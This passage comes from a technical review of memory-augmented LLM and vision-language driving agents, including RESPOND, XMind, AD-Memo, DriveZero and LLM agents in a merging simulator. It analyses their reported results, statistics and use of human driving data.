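Fifteen cells with four levels each allow about a billion strings, so exact matches are rare in unfamiliar traffic. RESPOND therefore has a second layer of memory for fragments, such as "danger in front, so change lane" or "danger on the left, so don't move left".

When the risk ahead or behind is high, the system searches its memory for an exact match with a confirmed action. If it finds one, it carries out that action without using the language model, GPT-4o-mini. If it finds only a partial match, it removes the unsafe options and the model chooses among the rest. If it finds nothing, the model chooses using only the scene and its risk values. Memory therefore partly replaces the model's reasoning here, whereas in DiLu it only supplies examples.

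Reflection is also more mechanical. After a crash during a lane change, the system marks that side as unsafe under the current pattern and stores the mirror image for the other side. It uses a larger model, GPT-4o, only for other kinds of crash.

Chen and colleagues tested the agent in Highway-env with and without its two layers. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Version | 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3.0 |
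|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 70 | 65 | 35 |
| RESPOND, no memory | 70 | 55 | 35 |
| RESPOND, exact patterns only | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| RESPOND, patterns and fragments | 100 | 80 | 70 |

All these rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 drives per setting. If so, the full system completed 50 of 60 drives and the version without memory completed 32 of 60, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This comparison is the best evidence among these systems that remembering past risks prevents collisions, at least in the simulator where the agent collected its memories.

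The comparison with DiLu is less informative. The DiLu figures match those Wen and colleagues published using GPT-3.5, an older model. Even without memory, RESPOND did about as well as DiLu did with it, partly because RESPOND's prompt includes the risk in each direction. Without those values, its success rate in the lightest traffic fell from 70% to 50%. In another of Chen and colleagues' tables, DiLu scored 93% on four lanes at the same density when it decided ten times a second instead of once. Changing the test conditions can therefore affect the results as much as a new memory system does.

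Chen and colleagues also report that RESPOND learned from only six crashes, compared with about 40 for DiLu. The DiLu figure seems to be a mistake. DiLu had 40 experiences in memory, but it stores successful decisions as well as corrected ones, so it need not have crashed 40 times. In a more convincing test, they provoked particular kinds of collision and then presented similar situations with different traffic. After a single correction, the full system avoided all repeats of collisions with cars in front or behind and 97% of those at the side. With exact patterns alone, it avoided 57%.

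RESPOND was then tested on 53 dangerous lane changes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. For each one, it chose an action for the moment just before the lane change. Experts judged its choice safer than the human driver's in 45 cases, comparable in 5 and worse in 3. This is little evidence about the value of memory, since the agent had no matching experience and relied on the risk values. The selection of cases also favoured the agent, because every human lane change left less than four seconds to a collision with the car behind, so almost any other action would look better. The experts also saw the video replay, so they knew how the human's decision had turned out.

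### Cases with tested alternatives

A record of a past situation contains evidence only about the action the agent took. Reflection adds a model's opinion of what would have been better, which may be wrong. In *XMind* (November 2026), Guo, Dai and colleagues instead try the alternative actions in the simulator.

XMind's grid has four rows (further ahead, just ahead, alongside and behind) and three columns (left lane, own lane and right lane). Each vehicle receives a risk between 0 and 1, usually from the overlap between its risk field and that of the agent's car. When the car is closing at more than 5 m/s on one that is moving at less than 5 m/s, the risk comes from TTC instead:

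risk = (6 − TTC) / 3, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The risk is zero at six seconds and reaches its maximum at three. A cell gets level 0 if its risk is below 0.5, level 1 from 0.5 to below 0.7, and level 2 at 0.7 or above. A missing lane also gets level 2, so the edge of the road is rated the same as a dangerous neighbour.

After each practice drive, XMind looks for one moment worth storing:

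1. If the drive ended in a crash, it searches backwards for the last decision at which some action would still have avoided it. If there was no crash, it takes the first moment at which the risk peaked, provided that this reached level 1.
2. It copies the traffic at that moment and tries every available action for one step. A simple driving program then takes over for the rest of four seconds. There are two such programs, one that follows the car ahead according to the IDM and one that always picks the action with the lowest risk.
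3. It repeats this under four traffic conditions. One leaves the other vehicles as they were, and three change their motion by some factor.
4. It sorts the actions by the share of conditions, q, in which neither program avoids a collision.

An action is recoverable if q = 0, dangerous if q is at least 0.5, and uncertain in between. With only four conditions, "uncertain" means that the action failed in exactly one. Among the recoverable actions, the preferred one has the highest value of

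progress − 0.5 × average peak risk

XMind stores the case only if it contains at least one recoverable action and one dangerous one. If every action would have worked, there is nothing to learn from the choice. The language model also adds a short reflection, this time with access to the test results.

With five actions, one case takes up to 40 short simulations. These are much better evidence than an opinion, but the criterion for "recoverable" is lenient, because only one of the two programs has to escape in each condition, and it can be a different one each time. The label therefore shows that a way out existed for the next four seconds, but the agent might not find it.

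### Thinking twice

While driving, the language model first makes a decision using its working memory, which holds the last three observations. If no vehicle has reached risk level 1, that decision stands. Otherwise, XMind searches for stored cases with the same type of scenario in which the greatest danger lies in the same direction. It ranks them by a weighted sum of how well their grid and description match the current ones. On straight roads, it also tries the mirror image of each case.

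If the preferred action in the best match is the same as the model's decision, the decision stands. Otherwise, the model receives the case, with all its test results, and decides again, though it may keep its first choice. Reconsidering only when the actions differ saves calls to the model and prevents loosely related memories from disturbing decisions that already match them.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a recorded scene in which the human driver changed to the left lane. A vehicle ahead had a risk of 0.95, and the agent first chose "slower". The best-matching past case had a risk of 0.91 straight ahead. In that case, "lane right" had avoided a collision in all four conditions, while slowing down, accelerating, keeping speed and moving left had always led to one. The agent then switched to "lane right".

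The stored case shows that slowing down failed once in similar traffic. Two similar risk values don't show whether it would have failed here, because that depends on the exact gap and speeds. "Slower" in Highway-env also lowers the target speed by just one step, so braking may seem not to work partly because of the limited actions the simulator offers. The peak risk of "lane right" in the stored case was 0.73, which is still in XMind's highest risk class.

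### XMind's results in simulation

Guo and colleagues compared XMind in Highway-env with DiLu, RESPOND and KoMA, a system for several cooperating agents that they ran with only one. All four used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the results were not confounded by differences between models, as in earlier comparisons. Each system built its own memory from the same practice drives. The table shows the success rate in per cent, with the mean speed in m/s in brackets.

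| Agent | Four lanes, traffic density 2.5 | Five lanes, traffic density 2.5 | Five lanes, traffic density 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 70.0 (13.0) | 73.3 (15.2) | 46.7 (13.3) |
| KoMA | 73.3 (13.8) | 66.7 (15.8) | 60.0 (14.9) |
| RESPOND | 86.7 (12.3) | 83.3 (12.9) | 76.7 (10.6) |
| XMind | 93.3 (10.7) | 90.0 (11.7) | 83.3 (11.0) |

XMind had the fewest collisions in every setting. It also drove about 20% more slowly than DiLu, at roughly 40 km/h on a simulated motorway, and slower driving prevents some collisions by itself. Speed doesn't explain XMind's lead over RESPOND in the densest traffic, where XMind was slightly faster. But XMind's successful drives in that setting came closer to collisions, with the lowest time to collision (TTC) in each drive averaging 4.4 seconds, compared with 5.7 for RESPOND. XMind's average may be lower partly because it completed some difficult drives that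 RESPOND did not, and only completed drives count towards the average.

None of these agents is close to safe. In the densest traffic, XMind had a collision about every 1.7 km, assuming each step lasts one second, as in DiLu's tests.

The lead over RESPOND is 6.6 or 6.7 points in each setting, and how much it means depends on the number of drives. Guo and colleagues state that they ran 90 drives per setting, in three rounds of 30. Yet all 12 success rates in the table are multiples of 1/30. With 90 drives, only about one rate in three would be a multiple of 1/30, so the odds of getting 12 by chance are around one in half a million. Most of the rates probably come from a single round of 30, or from rounds that gave identical results.

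The usual way to calculate which true rates are consistent with a result is the 95% Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of drives and z is 1.96. For XMind's 93.3%, the interval is about 79 to 98% with 30 drives and 86 to 97% with 90. For RESPOND's 86.7%, it is about 70 to 95% with 30 drives and 78 to 92% with 90.

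If each setting had 30 drives, a lead of 6.6 points is a difference of two drives, which could be luck. If each had 90, the difference is six drives, which could still be chance in a single setting. Combining the three settings gives stronger evidence only if each had 90 drives. XMind would then have completed 240 of 270 drives and RESPOND 222, and chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. With 30 drives per setting, the totals would be 80 and 74 out of 90, and chance would produce a difference that large about 20% of the time. XMind's 36.6-point lead over DiLu in the densest traffic is convincing with either number of drives.

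### Which part of the memory helps?

Guo and colleagues also removed parts of XMind, in the densest traffic and on a fresh set of drives.

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 50.0 |
| Working memory only | 66.7 |
| Stored cases found by text alone | 73.3 |
| Stored cases found by risk grid alone | 80.0 |
| Preferred action from reflection, without simulated tests | 78.9 |
| Full system, cases from other scenarios | 83.3 |
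| Full system, cases from matching scenarios | 90.0 |

The increase from 50.0% to 83.3% is large enough to trust even with 30 drives, so memory as a whole made this agent safer. The effects of its individual parts are harder to separate. Half of the gain came from working memory, which is just the last three observations. The stored cases added another 16.6 points, which is five drives in 30 and could be chance.

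The simulated tests are XMind's main new idea, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Without them, success fell by 4.4 points, to 78.9%. That is the only rate in either table that fits 90 drives (71 successes) and not 30. Even if both versions had 90 drives, the difference would be four successes. Testing alternatives may well produce better memories than reflection does, but this experiment is too small to show it.

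Cases from matching scenarios gave the highest rate, which is consistent with the finding in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* that poorly matched experience can make an agent worse. This is a concern for real cars because drivers most need help in rare situations, which are the least likely to have a close match in memory.

*When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (October 2026) challenges this whole line of work. It tested several kinds of memory in Highway-env with two controls that earlier experiments lacked. The first control repeated the collection of practice drives several times, since a memory may do well only because of the particular drives used to build it. The second replaced the memories with filler text of the same length, since a longer prompt can change a model's decisions regardless of its content. The effects came mostly from which drives were used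 and how the prompt was put together, and much less from what the memory stored. The study's own strongest result disappeared when the researchers collected the drives again.

The study used a weak planner and one simulator, and its conclusion is limited to that combination, so it doesn't refute XMind or RESPOND. But neither of those papers reports results for several independently collected memories or for filler text. Without these controls, much of the gain credited to memory design may come from a lucky set of practice drives.

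### Recorded human drivers as a yardstick

Guo and colleagues used the K-Risk dataset to test whether memories from a simulator help in real traffic. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) introduced K-Risk, which contains 31,398 dangerous events from 20 collections of recorded traffic. Guo's team chose 231 events with hard braking or a vehicle cutting in: 86 from highD, 107 from the American NGSIM recordings and 38 from an "extreme" subset of near-collisions. They compared the agent's action with the human's at each decision in these events, first when the agent had only working memory and then when it also had 30 stored cases.

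| Recordings (decisions) | Reduction in peak risk against the human (%) | Safer than the human (%) | Riskier than the human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD (319) | 1.68 → 3.64 | 15.4 → 16.6 | 7.5 → 6.0 |
| NGSIM (468) | 7.43 → 9.12 | 32.1 → 35.3 | 13.3 → 13.5 |
| Extreme (138) | 2.01 → 1.76 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 10.2 → 12.3 |

In each cell, the first figure is without stored cases and the second is with them. Most of the agent's decisions were about as safe as the human's. When they differed, the agent's was more often safer, even without stored cases. Adding stored cases slightly increased the number of safer decisions on highD and NGSIM, with a gain of four out of 319 decisions on highD.

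In the extreme events, the stored cases slightly raised the risk. They led the agent to change lanes twice and once to keep its speed instead of slowing down. Those three decisions would account for the whole rise in riskier choices, from 14 to 17 out of 138. The number is small, but these are the events in which remembering danger should help most. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) discusses the same problem in other agents that act in an environment, where an action from a relevant memory may have worked before but be wrong now.

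"Safer than the human" also has a narrow meaning here, because the score comes from XMind's own simulator. The simulator reduces the human's action to one of the five meta-actions, lets the two simple programs drive on from there, and scores the result with the same risk formula that XMind uses to choose its preferred actions. The score doesn't include what the human did next or how it ended. An agent that picks actions by a formula will tend to do well on that formula, so a fair comparison would need a scoring method that wasn't used to build the memory.

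### Remembering the last ten seconds

Working memory accounted for half of XMind's improvement, and it serves a different purpose from a store of past drives. For example, at an all-way stop, where the first car to arrive goes first, a driver must remember the order in which the cars arrived, because a single image of the stopped cars doesn't show it.

A vision-language-action model could in principle look back at its camera images, but images take up many tokens (the units of text and image that a model processes). With four cameras taking ten pictures a second, 0.4 seconds of images fill 3,200 tokens, and four seconds would fill 32,000. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents AD-Memo, a system trained to take written notes instead. Every 0.4 seconds, it writes a sentence about the things that could affect its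 driving, such as "left car arrives at the crossing", and it reads its notes from roughly the last ten seconds before it plans the next path.

The model first learned from reference notes, which a rule-based program produced for all-way stops and another language model wrote for other traffic. It then practised with its own notes, so that it would not encounter its mistakes for the first time on the road. The camera images in this practice came from recordings, so the model's notes affected its later decisions but its driving did not.

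In open-loop tests at all-way stops, AD-Memo's paths were on average 1.87 m from the human driver's over 6.4 seconds, compared with 1.95 m for a model with the same training but no notes. AD-Memo predicted the moment of driving off within the allowed margin 45.0% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the model without notes, and the two rolled through stops about equally often. In 9,112 clips of more varied traffic, the error was 1.86 m with notes and 1.88 m without. These differences are small, and no test has yet shown whether they would prevent a collision.

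Notes helped much more with questions about the scene. AD-Memo correctly answered 51.7% of the questions about who had arrived first, compared with 35.3% for the model without notes. Accurate notes would help further. At an earlier stage of training, the model answered 46.0% correctly with its own notes and 89.5% with reference notes. The reference notes also brought its paths closer to the human driver's, though they made no difference to the driving in varied traffic. So the model's main weakness at junctions is the accuracy of its notes, while a short memory may matter less elsewhere.

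XMind's larger gain from working memory is consistent with AD-Memo's result, because without that memory XMind's model received a description of only a single instant. AD-Memo's competitor always had the last few images and the car's recent path, which were already enough to detect most of what was moving.

How the notes were written also mattered. Yan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model, the last image of a drive and notes from their own model, then asked it questions about the scene. On one benchmark, notes that followed each object over time raised its accuracy from 62.6% to 67.0%, while notes that described every moment separately lowered it to 60.4%. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly concluded that the traffic light was red because the moment-by-moment notes repeatedly described the car as stopped.

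## How is human driving built into these agents?

The experience memories described so far mostly record what an agent did in a simulator. Designers also draw on people, using recorded paths, interviews with drivers, riders' comments and formulas for how dangerous a scene feels. Some recent systems learn to drive without any human examples, so it is unclear how much of this human input is needed.

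### Recorded paths as training targets

Imitation is the most common method. The model receives a recorded scene, and training makes it more likely to produce the path the human driver took. *GPT-Driver* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) applied this to GPT-3.5 in October 2023, a month before the first version of Agent-Driver. The prompt lists the car's speed and acceleration, its path over the last two seconds, nearby objects with their predicted movements, and a goal such as "right". The model outputs the objects that matter, a meta-action and a path of six points.

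Because the path is text, training can use the ordinary language-model formula:

loss = −Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the i-th piece of the human's path written as text, and P is the probability the model gives to that piece after seeing the earlier ones. The coordinate 23.17 consists of the pieces "23", "." and "17", so the model picks the metre first and then the centimetre. The model needs no new parts, but the formula treats the pieces as unrelated symbols, so if the human's value was 23, it doesn't count 24 as a smaller error than 50.

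The model imitates human drivers only in the path it plans. Its stated reasoning imitates the output of a program that Mao and colleagues wrote, which extended the car's current motion and marked any object in the way as important.

In the open-loop test on nuScenes, GPT-Driver's paths were on average 0.84 m from the human driver's, compared with 1.03 m for UniAD. But they collided more often, in 0.44% of cases compared with 0.31%. Closer imitation doesn't guarantee fewer collisions, because a path can stay within a metre of the human driver's and still hit a parked car.

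The language model's clearest advantage was that it needed little data. With 1% of the training scenes, its error was 1.89 m, compared with 5.37 m for UniAD. But like Agent-Driver, it still needed training. When Mao and colleagues put examples in the prompt instead of training it, with room for five at most, the error was 3.17 m and 5.30% of the paths collided.

Later VLA models imitate people directly from camera images. AutoVLA (2025) builds on the open model Qwen2.5-VL. It chooses from a fixed set of short, physically possible movements instead of writing out coordinates. It learns first from human paths and then improves through reinforcement learning. In a comparison in *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), AutoVLA scored 89.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM. DriveVLA-W0, another VLA model trained on human paths, scored 90.2, and the recorded human drivers scored 94.8.

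### Drivers' own accounts

A recorded path does not show why a driver acted as they did, so Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed drivers for *Driving Style Alignment for LLM-powered Driver Agent*. Twenty-four people, from novices to professionals, drove a 5.7 km urban route while cameras, an eye tracker and the car's own sensors recorded them. Explaining their thoughts while driving would have been unsafe, so the drivers were interviewed straight afterwards, usually for one and a half to two hours. They watched the recordings and explained each acceleration, turn and lane change, from what they had noticed to what they did.

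The researchers then compared drivers' questionnaire answers with the car's data to identify distinct driving styles. Three drivers who described themselves as risky averaged 7.4 to 7.7 m/s, compared with 6.4 m/s for the whole group. Two who described themselves as careful averaged about 5.2 m/s. A few others reported a style that didn't show in their driving. The final examples, labelled "risky" and "cautious", may therefore come from as few as five people.

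Each example consists of a situation, the human driver's reasoning and the action taken. GPT-4, acting as the driver, receives these examples in its prompt as solved cases. A second GPT-4 agent, the coach, receives them as models of good driving and reviews the driver agent's recent decisions. When the coach rates a decision as bad, it writes a new guideline, which stays in the prompt from then on. A few interviews can thus influence decisions in situations that none of the human drivers described.

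Yang and colleagues tested the agents in a CARLA town where other road users tended to change lanes suddenly and run red lights. The table gives collisions per kilometre.

| Use of the examples | Cautious | No style | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the driver's prompt only | 1.46 | 2.12 | 3.04 |
| Through the coach only | 1.31 | 1.53 | 3.52 |
| Both | 0.73 | not tested | 4.78 |

The order is the same in every row, so the accounts probably changed how the agent drove. How much they changed it is uncertain because each version drove only about 1.5 km. Over that distance, the rates in the last row amount to roughly one collision compared with seven. The simulator also ran in slow motion because GPT-4 took several seconds to answer.

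In an online survey, 198 licensed drivers ranked 30-second clips by risk and rated the cautious agents least risky, especially the one with both examples and a coach. They saw no significant difference between the agent with risky examples in its prompt and the one given no driving style, because both looked very risky.

Another 59 people rated how risky, intelligent and human-like the driving in the clips was. They considered riskier driving less intelligent (a correlation of −0.59) but slightly more human-like (0.17). The second correlation is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the scores, and each version appeared in only one clip. Still, it suggests that viewers may associate human driving with taking risks. One viewer compared the riskiest agent to "an experienced driver who is showing off his driving skills".

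*PersonaDrive* (2026) applies a similar idea to a VLA model. It retrieves human demonstrations of a chosen style and instructs the model to imitate them.

### What a particular rider wants

A style shared by several drivers may not suit the person in the car. The LLM4AD framework of Cui and colleagues therefore keeps a profile for each rider. The language model receives five kinds of text and returns two:

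(I, F, H, S, C) → (P, R)

I is the rider's command, F the rider's feedback, H the history from the profile, S a set of standing instructions such as traffic rules, and C a description of the scene. P is a short program for the car to run, and R is the reasoning behind it. If the rider says "hurry", the program might raise the target speed by a specific amount. After the trip, the system stores the command, the program and the rider's feedback, and adds them to the prompt next time. A complaint can therefore take effect on the next trip without retraining the model.

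Talk2Drive put this design into a real car, with GPT-4 writing the programs and a person at the wheel who could take over. The takeover rate, or how often that person took over, fell in motorway, intersection and parking tests. The memory of earlier trips reduced it by up to a further 65.2%.

That figure is the best case, and it is relative, so it doesn't show how many takeovers remained. People also take over when they are uncomfortable, not only when they are in danger. If a rider likes speed and the car learns to drive fast, the rider will take over less often, but the car will be no safer.

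*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined safety by running Talk2Drive's published code with several models. It found problems with response time and with the models' values even under ideal test conditions, but it did not estimate how often these problems would occur on the road.

Newer work builds the preference into the driving model itself. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, trained a VLA model on data from several real drivers, giving each driver an embedding that represents their habits. Conversational instructions can temporarily adjust the driving further. Participants in the user studies could recognize each driver's style in the results. *Drive My Way* reports that in closed-loop tests, aggressive instructions shortened the following distance, while conservative ones brought the largest gains in driving score and success rate. Hao, Jing and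 colleagues (2026), in *StyleDrive*, found that giving end-to-end models a style preference brought their paths closer to human demonstrations.

Riders don't always put their discomfort into words. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety*, proposed measuring it. In their plan, people drive or walk through a CARLA simulation alongside the self-driving car, wearing a headset, a wristband that records heart rate and sweating, and an eye tracker. If a person's heart rate jumps when the car changes lanes abruptly, a language model records this as a vote against the manoeuvre. Smooth, confident handling of the person's own vehicle counts as a positive sign. Training then maximizes the average of

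r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x stands for the sensor readings, y for the car's action, and r for a score learned from the human reactions. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the new policy π close to the original policy π₀.

Sun and colleagues tested almost none of this. They set up the equipment and showed GPT-4o suggesting how to overtake, how to reverse away from a building after a collision, and how a person should follow a slow car. They did not train a driving model on the feedback, and they left recruiting participants for later work. A heart rate can rise for many reasons, so the language model would have to guess which event caused the increase.

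### A formula for perceived risk

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) took a more mathematical approach with the driver risk field, an idea that RESPOND and XMind later used in their memories. They treated perceived risk as the driver's belief about where the car might soon be, multiplied by how bad it would be to hit whatever is there. The belief has the form

field = p(s − vt)² × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

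σ = (m + k|δ|)s + c

Here s is the distance along the path the car will follow if the driver holds the steering wheel still, and d is the sideways distance from that path. The car's speed is v, the driver looks t seconds ahead, and δ is the steering angle. The constants p, m and k set the shape, and c is a quarter of the car's width. The result is a ridge in front of the car that is highest at the bumper, falls to zero at the distance vt, and widens further out, where the driver is less sure of the car's position.

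Each object has a cost, and the total is

perceived risk = Σ (cost × field)

over all points of a grid. Suppose the driver looks 3 seconds ahead and there is an obstacle 30 m away on the car's path. At 10 m/s, the field just reaches zero there, so the obstacle adds no risk. At 20 m/s, the field extends to 60 m, and its height at the obstacle is a quarter of its height at the bumper. Slowing down therefore lowers the perceived risk even though the obstacle hasn't moved. Kolekar and colleagues connected the field to a controller that keeps the risk below a threshold, and human-like driving emerged without separate rules for each situation.

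Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDrive*, turned this into input for GPT-4. The original field covers only the area ahead, so they added the fields of the vehicles behind, which measure the risk of those vehicles hitting the agent's car. In one published scene, the total risk is 46,980, and two of the six vehicles contribute 15,705 and 13,844 of it. These numbers have no natural unit, but they show the model which vehicles matter most. GPT-4 receives them with a description of the scene and similar past cases, and chooses to accelerate, decelerate, change lanes or do nothing. A reflection step checks the choice and stores it.

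Zhou and colleagues report a safety rate of 100% and more than 85% agreement with the human drivers on recordings of dangerous moments on motorways, at intersections and at roundabouts. The system seems to work through recorded scenes one at a time and compare each decision with the driver's next action. If so, the 100% means that no single decision was unsafe, not that the agent can drive without crashing.

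The formula also describes how risky a scene feels to a driver, not how likely a crash is. It has no term for ice on the road, for example, so an agent that relies on it may underestimate the danger, as a driver might.

### Learning without human examples

Recordings of human driving have gaps that more imitation training cannot easily fill. Each recording shows only one path, though others might have been just as good, and few show a driver recovering from a mistake. A model trained on them that drifts off course therefore soon reaches situations that were not in its training data, and its errors grow.

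*DriveZero*, published by the carmaker Xiaomi in September 2026, avoids this by letting a policy practise. The policy, called DriveRL, is a small neural network without a language model. It receives the exact positions of everything around it and starts with random behaviour. Its practice worlds begin from recorded nuPlan scenes, after which its own actions determine what happens to its car. At each step it earns

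reward = h + (1 − e)(g + Q/110)

where h is a penalty for a collision or for leaving the road, and e is 1 if such an event has just ended the drive and 0 otherwise. Reaching the goal earns a single bonus g of 0.5. Q is the product of six scores between 0 and 1, for keeping to the lane, staying near its centre, avoiding the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speed. Since the scores are multiplied, a smooth ride cannot make up for tailgating. The division by 110 spreads this part of the reward over the steps of a drive. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, which at full length comes to some 330 years of simulated driving.

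The researchers compared DriveRL with the recorded human paths replayed in the same simulator. The table gives nuPlan's closed-loop score, which combines progress, safety, rule-following and comfort into a number from 0 to 100.

| Test set | Traffic replays its recording: human → DriveRL | Traffic reacts: human → DriveRL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (1,118 scenes) | 93.53 → 95.16 | 80.32 → 94.25 |
| Random (261 scenes) | 94.03 → 94.50 | 75.86 → 95.00 |
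| Hard (272 scenes) | 85.96 → 89.97 | 68.80 → 89.18 |

The large gaps on the right are not evidence of superhuman driving, because the replayed human cannot react to other cars. When the traffic reacts according to the IDM, those cars may no longer be where they were in the recording, and a real person would brake for them. The comparison on the left is fairer, and DriveRL leads there by half a point to four points. In *TerraZero* (2026), a policy that learned only by driving among copies of itself also outscored the specialized planners on nuPlan, which supports the general result.

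nuPlan's score ignores red lights, so a higher score does not always mean better driving. In a separate experiment, the Xiaomi team found that a policy that could see red lights but had no incentive to obey them ran them in 3.88% of the scenes in which the human had complied. Adding an incentive reduced this to 2.03% but also lowered all the nuPlan scores, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. A policy trained by reward needs someone to include the red-light rule, which a policy trained by imitation could learn from the recordings.

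DriveRL can't drive from camera images, so the researchers trained a second model, DriveZero itself, to reproduce DriveRL's paths from four cameras. It proposes 64 paths and picks the one it expects to score best. On NAVSIM, the score is

collision score × road score × (5 × TTC + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

with each part between 0 and 1. The table shows the main parts as percentages.

| Driver | No collision | On the road | TTC | Progress | Total |
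|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| AutoVLA | 98.4 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero, extra simulated scenes | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

The humans lost points almost entirely for making less progress. DriveZero matched or beat their total score by making more progress, but did worse on all three safety measures. Xiaomi's published examples show people hesitating or staying stopped on a road that appears clear, where the model drives on. The model may sometimes be right to drive on, but a person may also have been waiting for something the score doesn't measure. DriveZero also learned to choose among its paths using the components of this same score, which gives it an advantage in the test.

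DriveZero's lead over the VLA models doesn't prove that imitation is the weaker method, because the models differ in many other ways. DrivoR-Scale, an imitation-trained planner without language, scored 94.6 with extra simulated scenes. In the DriveZero researchers' own controlled comparison, a smaller version of DriveZero scored 93.92 when it learned from human paths and 93.61 when it learned from DriveRL's. It reached 94.41 only when DriveRL also supplied paths to alternative destinations in the same scenes. So DriveRL's paths were no better to copy than human ones, but DriveRL has the advantage that it can also supply paths for cases no human drove.

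DriveRL still draws on human driving. The recordings supplied its starting scenes, and its practice goals were places the human driver had gone. People also decided what the reward should count as comfortable or safe. Xiaomi has run a version of DriveRL on a small fleet of cars and shown it on a crowded city road, but has published no collision or takeover figures.

### What imitation adds, and where it falls short

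Imitating human drivers gives an agent habits that designers find hard to write down. Other road users expect a car to yield, brake and merge in familiar ways, but a policy trained only to reach its goal without crashing isn't rewarded for doing so. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data such a policy needs to learn these habits in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

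Their policy practised among copies of itself. It gained a point for reaching its goal and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road. The researchers then added a small imitation model, trained on 30 minutes of human driving, and a penalty whenever the policy's choices strayed far from that model's:

training loss = practice loss + λ × difference from the imitation model

They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed recorded movements. The policy caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes without human data and in 0.7% with 30 minutes of it. The collisions were also milder with human data. The share with a speed change of more than 15 mph (24 km/h), above which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

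Human data changed the driving in ways that passengers and other drivers would notice. The policy without human data rushed, finishing its drives in an average of 38 steps, compared with 64 for the policy with human data. Cornelisse and colleagues saw the policy with human data leave larger gaps, cut in less and yield at intersections, though it was not explicitly rewarded for yielding.

The evidence on comfort is less consistent. NAVSIM's second version checks whether successive plans fit together smoothly. On its unaltered scenes, DriveRL scored 18.2 out of 100 on this measure and DrivoR-Scale 70.2, but another planner trained on human paths scored 28.4.

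In Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only to imitate 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice the rate of the practised policy, which used 30 minutes of human driving. When every vehicle in the scene ran the same model, the imitation-only model collided in 6.1% of cases and the practised policy in 0.2%. However, the imitation-only model resembled human drivers more closely on a standard measure of realism.

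The best results therefore came from using human driving to guide practice rather than replace it. The guided policies still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8% of the time in the 200 most difficult scenes. The replayed road users could not respond to the policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether real drivers would find its driving easy to predict.

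## Do the agents decide as human drivers do?

XMind compared the safety of its agent's actions with that of recorded drivers' actions, but did not test whether the agent made the same choices. A better test of whether agents decide as people do would put both in the same situation, let the drivers respond to each other, and compare the outcomes. The merging study by Mohammad and colleagues comes closest.

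### Two cars and no right of way

The human data came from *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), an experiment with nine pairs of people whose average age was 25. Each person used the pedals of a game controller to drive a simulated car, which they saw from above. The two cars came out of separate tunnels and approached a point where their roads joined. The drivers could not steer or talk to each other, and neither had right of way. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. The starting positions and speeds varied across 11 conditions, and in all of them the cars would collide if neither driver changed speed.

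Mohammad and colleagues recreated the task with two copies of the same model, one for each car. They tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without training either for the task. Once a second, each copy received a text description of both cars' speeds, the distance between them, the distance to the merge point and the last two seconds of movement. It chose whether to merge first or yield, explained its strategy in two or three sentences, and returned a plan of accelerations for the next four seconds. The car carried out the first second of the plan, and then the model planned again. Each model drove every starting condition ten times, for 110 runs per model, compared with 962 human trials that ended without a collision.

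### Who goes first

To find out what determined who went first, the researchers fitted the same formula to the human trials and to each model's runs:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × projected headway + b₂ × relative speed

The formula is a logistic regression, where P is the probability that the left car merges first. Projected headway is how far ahead that car would be at the merge point if both cars kept their initial speeds, and relative speed is how much faster it is moving at the start. The left side of the formula is the logarithm of the odds, so each coefficient b measures how strongly one quantity shifts the odds while the other stays the same.

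The last two columns of the table show the published coefficients applied to a left car with a projected headway of 2 m, first at equal speeds and then with the left car 0.8 m/s faster.

| Driver | Headway coefficient | Relative-speed coefficient | Left car first, equal speeds | Left car first when faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.11 | −3.30 | 87% | 33% |
| o3 | 1.11 | −0.57 (not significant) | 93% | 90% |
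| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | +2.12 | 75% | 94% |

Like people, both models were more likely to go first when the headway was greater. Each extra metre tripled the odds for people and for o3, and raised them by about 65% for Gemini.

Relative speed affected people and the agents differently. People tended to let the slower car go first, possibly because they give way to the car they can see in front. If two cars would reach the merge point at the same time, the slower one must be ahead beforehand. With five seconds to go, a car that is 0.8 m/s faster is 4 m behind. o3 showed no clear effect of relative speed, and its 109 usable runs are enough to rule out an effect as strong as the human one. Gemini, unlike people, tended to send the faster car first.

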